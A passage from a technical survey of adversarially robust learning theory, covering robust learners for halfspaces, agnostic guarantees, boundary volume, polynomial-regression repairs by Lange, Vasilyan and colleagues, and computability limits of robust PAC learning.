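The last three rows come from Degwekar and colleagues. In the fourth row, the hard problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string with a label, sometimes wrong, for whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. For the task in this row, an efficient learner can learn to generate new examples with either label, but it still cannot classify perturbed ones.

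All these tasks are artificial. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse: if an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification yielded cryptography, and suggest that for natural tasks we may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their argument is only weak evidence, because their definition of hardness requires one efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding a one-way function.

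### Halfspaces with clean and randomly flipped labels

For halfspaces in the realizable setting, RERM is efficient. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to r, a halfspace with weights a and boundary b is robustly correct on (x, y) when

y(a·x − b) > r(|a₁| + … + |a_n|).

Each example puts one such condition on a and b. The conditions are convex, and a linear program can find values that satisfy all of them. For Euclidean balls, the support vector machine also finds such values.

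In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020), Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi trace these results to two earlier papers. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time learner for the coordinate-wise adversary in 2019. In 2020, Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro extended this result to a broad family of perturbation sets, including balls in every ℓp norm. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient proper learner can in general robustly learn a slightly richer class, classifiers with quadratic boundaries, even in the realizable setting.

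Montasser, Goel and their co-authors also gave an efficient proper learner for random label noise, where each label is flipped independently with the same probability, below 1/2. The conditions above then usually have no common solution, because some come from wrong labels. But random flips are spread evenly over the examples and do not favour any particular wrong halfspace, whereas agnostic noise can be concentrated where it misleads the learner most.

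### Halfspaces in the agnostic setting

Agnostic learning of halfspaces is probably intractable for general distributions even without an adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore weaken the goal in two ways. The learner faces a slightly smaller radius than the benchmark, as in learning with tolerance, and its risk may be slightly more than the best risk:

(robust risk at radius (1 − ν)r) ≤ (1 + η)·(lowest robust risk at radius r) + ε.

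Here ν and η are constants between 0 and 1, the inputs have length at most 1, and the boundaries pass through the origin. The algorithm uses an online learner for halfspaces that makes at most M mistakes when some halfspace is robustly correct at radius r on every example it receives. A mistake here is a robust error at the smaller radius. The algorithm keeps a collection of training examples, empty at the start, and repeats these steps:

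1. Run the online learner on the collection to get a halfspace.
2. List the training examples on which this halfspace makes a robust error at the smaller radius. If there are none, return the halfspace. Otherwise, return it with probability 1/2.
3. If the algorithm has not stopped, add a random example from the list to the collection.

After M additions, the algorithm returns its latest halfspace.

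The algorithm may add an example on which even the best halfspace fails. But if the current halfspace makes more than 1 + η times as many robust errors as the best one, at least a fraction η/2 of the listed examples are safe to add, meaning that the best halfspace succeeds on them. With probability at least (η/4)^(M+1), the algorithm adds only safe examples and never stops too early. The online learner can make only a limited number of mistakes on safe examples, so the algorithm then ends with a halfspace that makes at most 1 + η times as many robust errors as the best one. Repeating the procedure about (4/η)^(M+1) times and keeping the output with the fewest robust errors makes success likely.

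For Euclidean balls M is of order 1/(νr)², so the total running time is

(1/η)^(order 1/(νr)²) · (a polynomial in n and 1/ε).

This is polynomial in n when r, ν and η are fixed, but the exponent grows quickly as they shrink. If all three are 0.1, M is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, and the procedure needs about 10^16,000 repetitions. For the coordinate-wise adversary, M is also proportional to log n, so the running time becomes n^(order log(1/η)/(νr)²), times a polynomial in 1/ε.

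Proper learners cannot do much better, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable logical formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant share of the clauses. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, under this assumption and for some small constant ν, no proper learner for the coordinate-wise adversary can achieve a factor of 1.5 in time n^(o(1/r²)), even if the running time also includes a polynomial in 1/ε and any function of 1/r. Any constant below 2 can replace 1.5.

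The proof starts from Label Cover, the problem of assigning labels to k points to satisfy many constraints. Trying every assignment takes time N^(order k) for an instance of size N, and under the hypothesis no algorithm is substantially faster. The proof turns the instance into a halfspace problem with r of order 1/√k, so 1/r² is of order k. A much faster proper learner would therefore solve Label Cover faster than the hypothesis allows. A 2019 result gives an algorithm and a lower bound that match in a similar way for Euclidean balls. Neither bound excludes a faster improper learner, and a proper learner might still be faster when ν is large, for example 0.9.

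### How an improper output can lose robustness

Theorists often assume Gaussian inputs to avoid the hardness of general distributions. The algorithm above is poorly suited to Gaussian inputs because a standard Gaussian input in n dimensions has length about √n. Scaling it down to length 1 turns the radius r into r/√n, so the exponent 1/r² becomes n/r².

Papers on the Gaussian setting usually bound two quantities separately. One is ordinary classification error, and the other is the *boundary volume*,

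Bdry_r(h) = Pr( h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z within distance r of x ).

A robust error occurs exactly when a classifier mislabels the original point or a perturbation of size at most r can change its prediction. Robust risk is therefore at least as large as the probability of either failure and at most the sum of the two probabilities. The probability of the second failure is called the boundary volume. A halfspace changes its prediction only across one flat boundary, so its boundary volume under the standard Gaussian is at most about 0.8r in every dimension.

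The standard agnostic learner in this setting, polynomial regression, finds the degree-k polynomial p that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| on the sample, where the labels y are 0 or 1. It then outputs 1 wherever p(x) is at least a threshold θ. If θ is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the classifier misclassifies (x, y) with probability at most |p(x) − y|, by the same argument as for the random thresholds on bagged votes. To come within ε of the best halfspace's error, k has to be about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is n^(order k). Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, describe the method as essentially optimal among statistical query algorithms.

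As *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) stresses, this method is inherently improper, because the boundary p(x) = θ is usually not flat. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) show in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that this can make the classifier much less robust. For example, the product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial of degree 100 whose sign changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero. At radius 0.01, the classifier given by that sign has boundary volume 0.55, compared with 0.008 for a halfspace.

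A classifier can be just as fragile when it is almost identical to a halfspace. For example, a polynomial of degree 201 can produce a classifier that matches the halfspace x₁ > 0 except on 100 strips, centred at x₁ = −0.99, −0.97 and so on up to 0.99, each 0.0001 wide, where its predictions are reversed. This classifier disagrees with the halfspace on less than 0.4% of inputs, but every input with x₁ between −1 and 1 is within 0.01 of a strip, so the boundary volume at that radius is at least 0.68. The error guarantee for polynomial regression does not exclude such an output.

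A proper learner avoids this problem without a separate step to handle the adversary, because every halfspace has small boundary volume. The 2021 paper gave a proper agnostic learner for Gaussian inputs, but the exponent of n in its running time was of order 1/ε⁴ up to logarithms, compared with 1/ε² for regression. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the exponent to order log(1/ε)/ε² for a single halfspace, which is close to the exponent for regression. For more general distributions, Lange and Vasilyan wrote in 2025 that they knew of no proper agnostic learner that runs faster than exponential time in n.

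### A repair for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan keep polynomial regression and repair its output. Their learner works for subgaussian isotropic log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube. For each input x, let φ(x) be the probability that a small random Gaussian shift changes the prediction. An input is *isolated* if φ(x) is well above 1/2.

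Halfspaces have no isolated inputs, since at least half of all shifts leave an input on its own side. In the example with strips, a random shift from inside a strip nearly always leaves it, so the inputs in the strips are isolated. The learner uses this difference in three steps:

1. It runs polynomial regression with extra convex constraints that keep the average of φ at order r + ε and the share of isolated inputs at order ε.
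2. It turns the polynomial into a classifier by using up to four thresholds in different parts of the space, because no single threshold may preserve all the bounds at once.
3. At each isolated input, it reverses the prediction.

The last step is a form of smoothing, like the local vote used with tolerance. It changes few predictions, so the error stays within order ε of the best halfspace's error. It also makes an input x robust whenever φ(x) is below 0.1. Random shifts from x and from a nearby point z land in much the same places, so if z has a different prediction from x, most shifts from z must change the prediction. Then z is isolated, and the learner reverses its prediction. Since φ is of order r + ε on average, the share of inputs where it is 0.1 or more is at most ten times that average.

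The final boundary volume is of order r + ε. The running time is n raised to a power of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as for ordinary regression. Because the output has a fixed form, a user can also check it without trusting whoever trained it. If every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic equivalent, there is an efficient test that never accepts a non-robust input and accepts all but a fraction of order r + ε of inputs.

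The repair does not extend even to intersections of two halfspaces. Suppose the true classifier outputs 1 only in a band of width r/100 between two parallel boundaries. The whole band is then isolated, and the last step would erase it. If r is much larger than ε, this adds more than ε to the error.

### Every class with a small boundary

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, replace the repair with a different constraint on the polynomial. They say that a function has *boundary profile* K if its boundary volume is at most Kr for every radius r. The benchmark is opt_K, the lowest classification error of any function with boundary profile K. For Gaussian inputs, their learner achieves

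error ≤ opt_K + ε and boundary volume ≤ order Kr.

Suppose a classifier thresholds the polynomial p at a random θ between 0 and 1. Its prediction changes inside the ball around x only if θ lies between the lowest and highest values of p on that ball. The expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average gap between these two values. A learner could minimise |p(x) − y| while keeping this gap small, but computing the highest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard. Limiting how fast p changes everywhere would not work either, because p has to rise steeply near the boundary to approximate a function with values 0 and 1.

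Lange and colleagues add one coordinate, a, and learn a polynomial Q(x, a) in n + 1 variables. The predictions come from Q(x, 0), while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower bounds on the predictions near x. In its ideal form, the learner solves this problem:

minimise the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|

subject to: average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) ≤ order Kr

and: length of the gradient of Q in x ≤ derivative of Q in a, at every point.

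The gradient constraint makes the bounds valid. If z is within distance r of x, consider the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), along which a falls at speed 1. The first n coordinates move at speed at most 1, so their movement raises Q no faster than the length of its gradient in x. Lowering a reduces Q at least that fast, so Q never increases along the line, and Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). By the same argument, Q never decreases along the line from (x, −r) to (z, 0), so Q(z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r).

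For the halfspace x₁ > 0, the function Φ((x₁ + a)/σ) satisfies the constraint, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and σ is small. Its derivatives in x₁ and a are equal. Moving a from −r to r changes the value a lot near the boundary and hardly at all far from it. Varying a therefore indicates how close an input is to the boundary, although the training data only include which side each input is on.

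For any function f with profile K, the corresponding choice is to move the boundary outwards by a and then smooth the result with Gaussian noise of size σ. Smoothing changes the predictions by about Kσ on average, so σ can be about ε/K. A polynomial can then approximate the smoothed function, but only if the learner allows tiny violations of the gradient constraint. A further round of smoothing ensures that the bounds still hold, after widening them slightly, for all but a share Kr/4 of inputs. The degree has to be of order 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴ up to logarithms, which gives a running time of

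n^(order K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴), again up to logarithms in the exponent.

The learner still has to choose thresholds. In the realizable case, one random threshold is enough, since at least four fifths of thresholds have error and boundary volume at most ten times their averages. In the agnostic setting, a factor of ten on opt_K is too large, so the learner instead finds three thresholds whose weighted averages of error and boundary volume are both low. It then cuts the space into parallel slabs and uses one threshold in each, so that every threshold gets a share of the errors and of the inputs near its boundary that matches its weight. A theorem about dividing several quantities at once guarantees that 24 cuts suffice, and these add at most about 19r to the boundary volume.

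The table gives the exponent of n for several classes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here s is the number of halfspaces. The lower bounds are for statistical query algorithms and hold even when the learner need not be robust.

| Class | Profile K | Exponent for any r | Exponent if Kr is at most order ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions of profile K | K | K²/ε⁴ | K²/ε² | K²/ε² |
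| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of s halfspaces | √(log s) | log s/ε⁴ | log s/ε² | log s/log log s + 1/ε² |
| Any function of s halfspaces | s | s²/ε⁴ | s²/ε² | s²/ε² |
| Convex sets | n^(1/4) | √n/ε⁴ | √n/ε² | √n/log n + 1/ε² |

When the radius is small, robustness adds almost nothing to the running time of agnostic learning. It is not known whether larger radii require the larger exponent. All these algorithms run in polynomial time only for fixed K and ε, and none is practical, since the exponent is already about 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the method of adding a coordinate.

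Since robust risk is at most the sum of error and boundary volume, setting ε = Kr gives

robust risk ≤ opt_K + order Kr

in time n^(order 1/r²), up to logarithms in the exponent. No function of profile K has robust risk below opt_K, so the learner also comes within order Kr of the best robust risk among these functions. This is weaker than the usual agnostic guarantee, because for a fixed radius the excess does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

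The assumption about the inputs is essential. If the distribution is uniform over exponentially many points that are far apart, any labelling of them can be robust, and a learner may need exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. However, the proof relies on an approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag have so far only announced.

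### Learners that no program can carry out

RERM may be impossible to compute even with unlimited time, because U(x) can be infinite. Suppose the adversary can replace the number i with any pair (i, t), and a hypothesis h labels (i, t) 1 if the i-th computer program stops after t steps, and labels every other input 0. A program can evaluate h at any single input. But deciding whether h makes a robust error on the number i with label 0 requires deciding whether the i-th program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

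Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner studied this issue in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024). They require the learner to be a program and its output to be a classifier that a program can evaluate. Some classes have a computable learner in the ordinary setting and are robustly learnable, but no robust learner for them is computable. But a computable robust learner need not be able to evaluate the robust loss. For example, if H contains only the hypothesis h above, the learner can return h without looking at any data.

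They also define a computable version of the robust shattering dimension σ. It must be finite for a computable robust learner to exist, but a finite value does not guarantee one.
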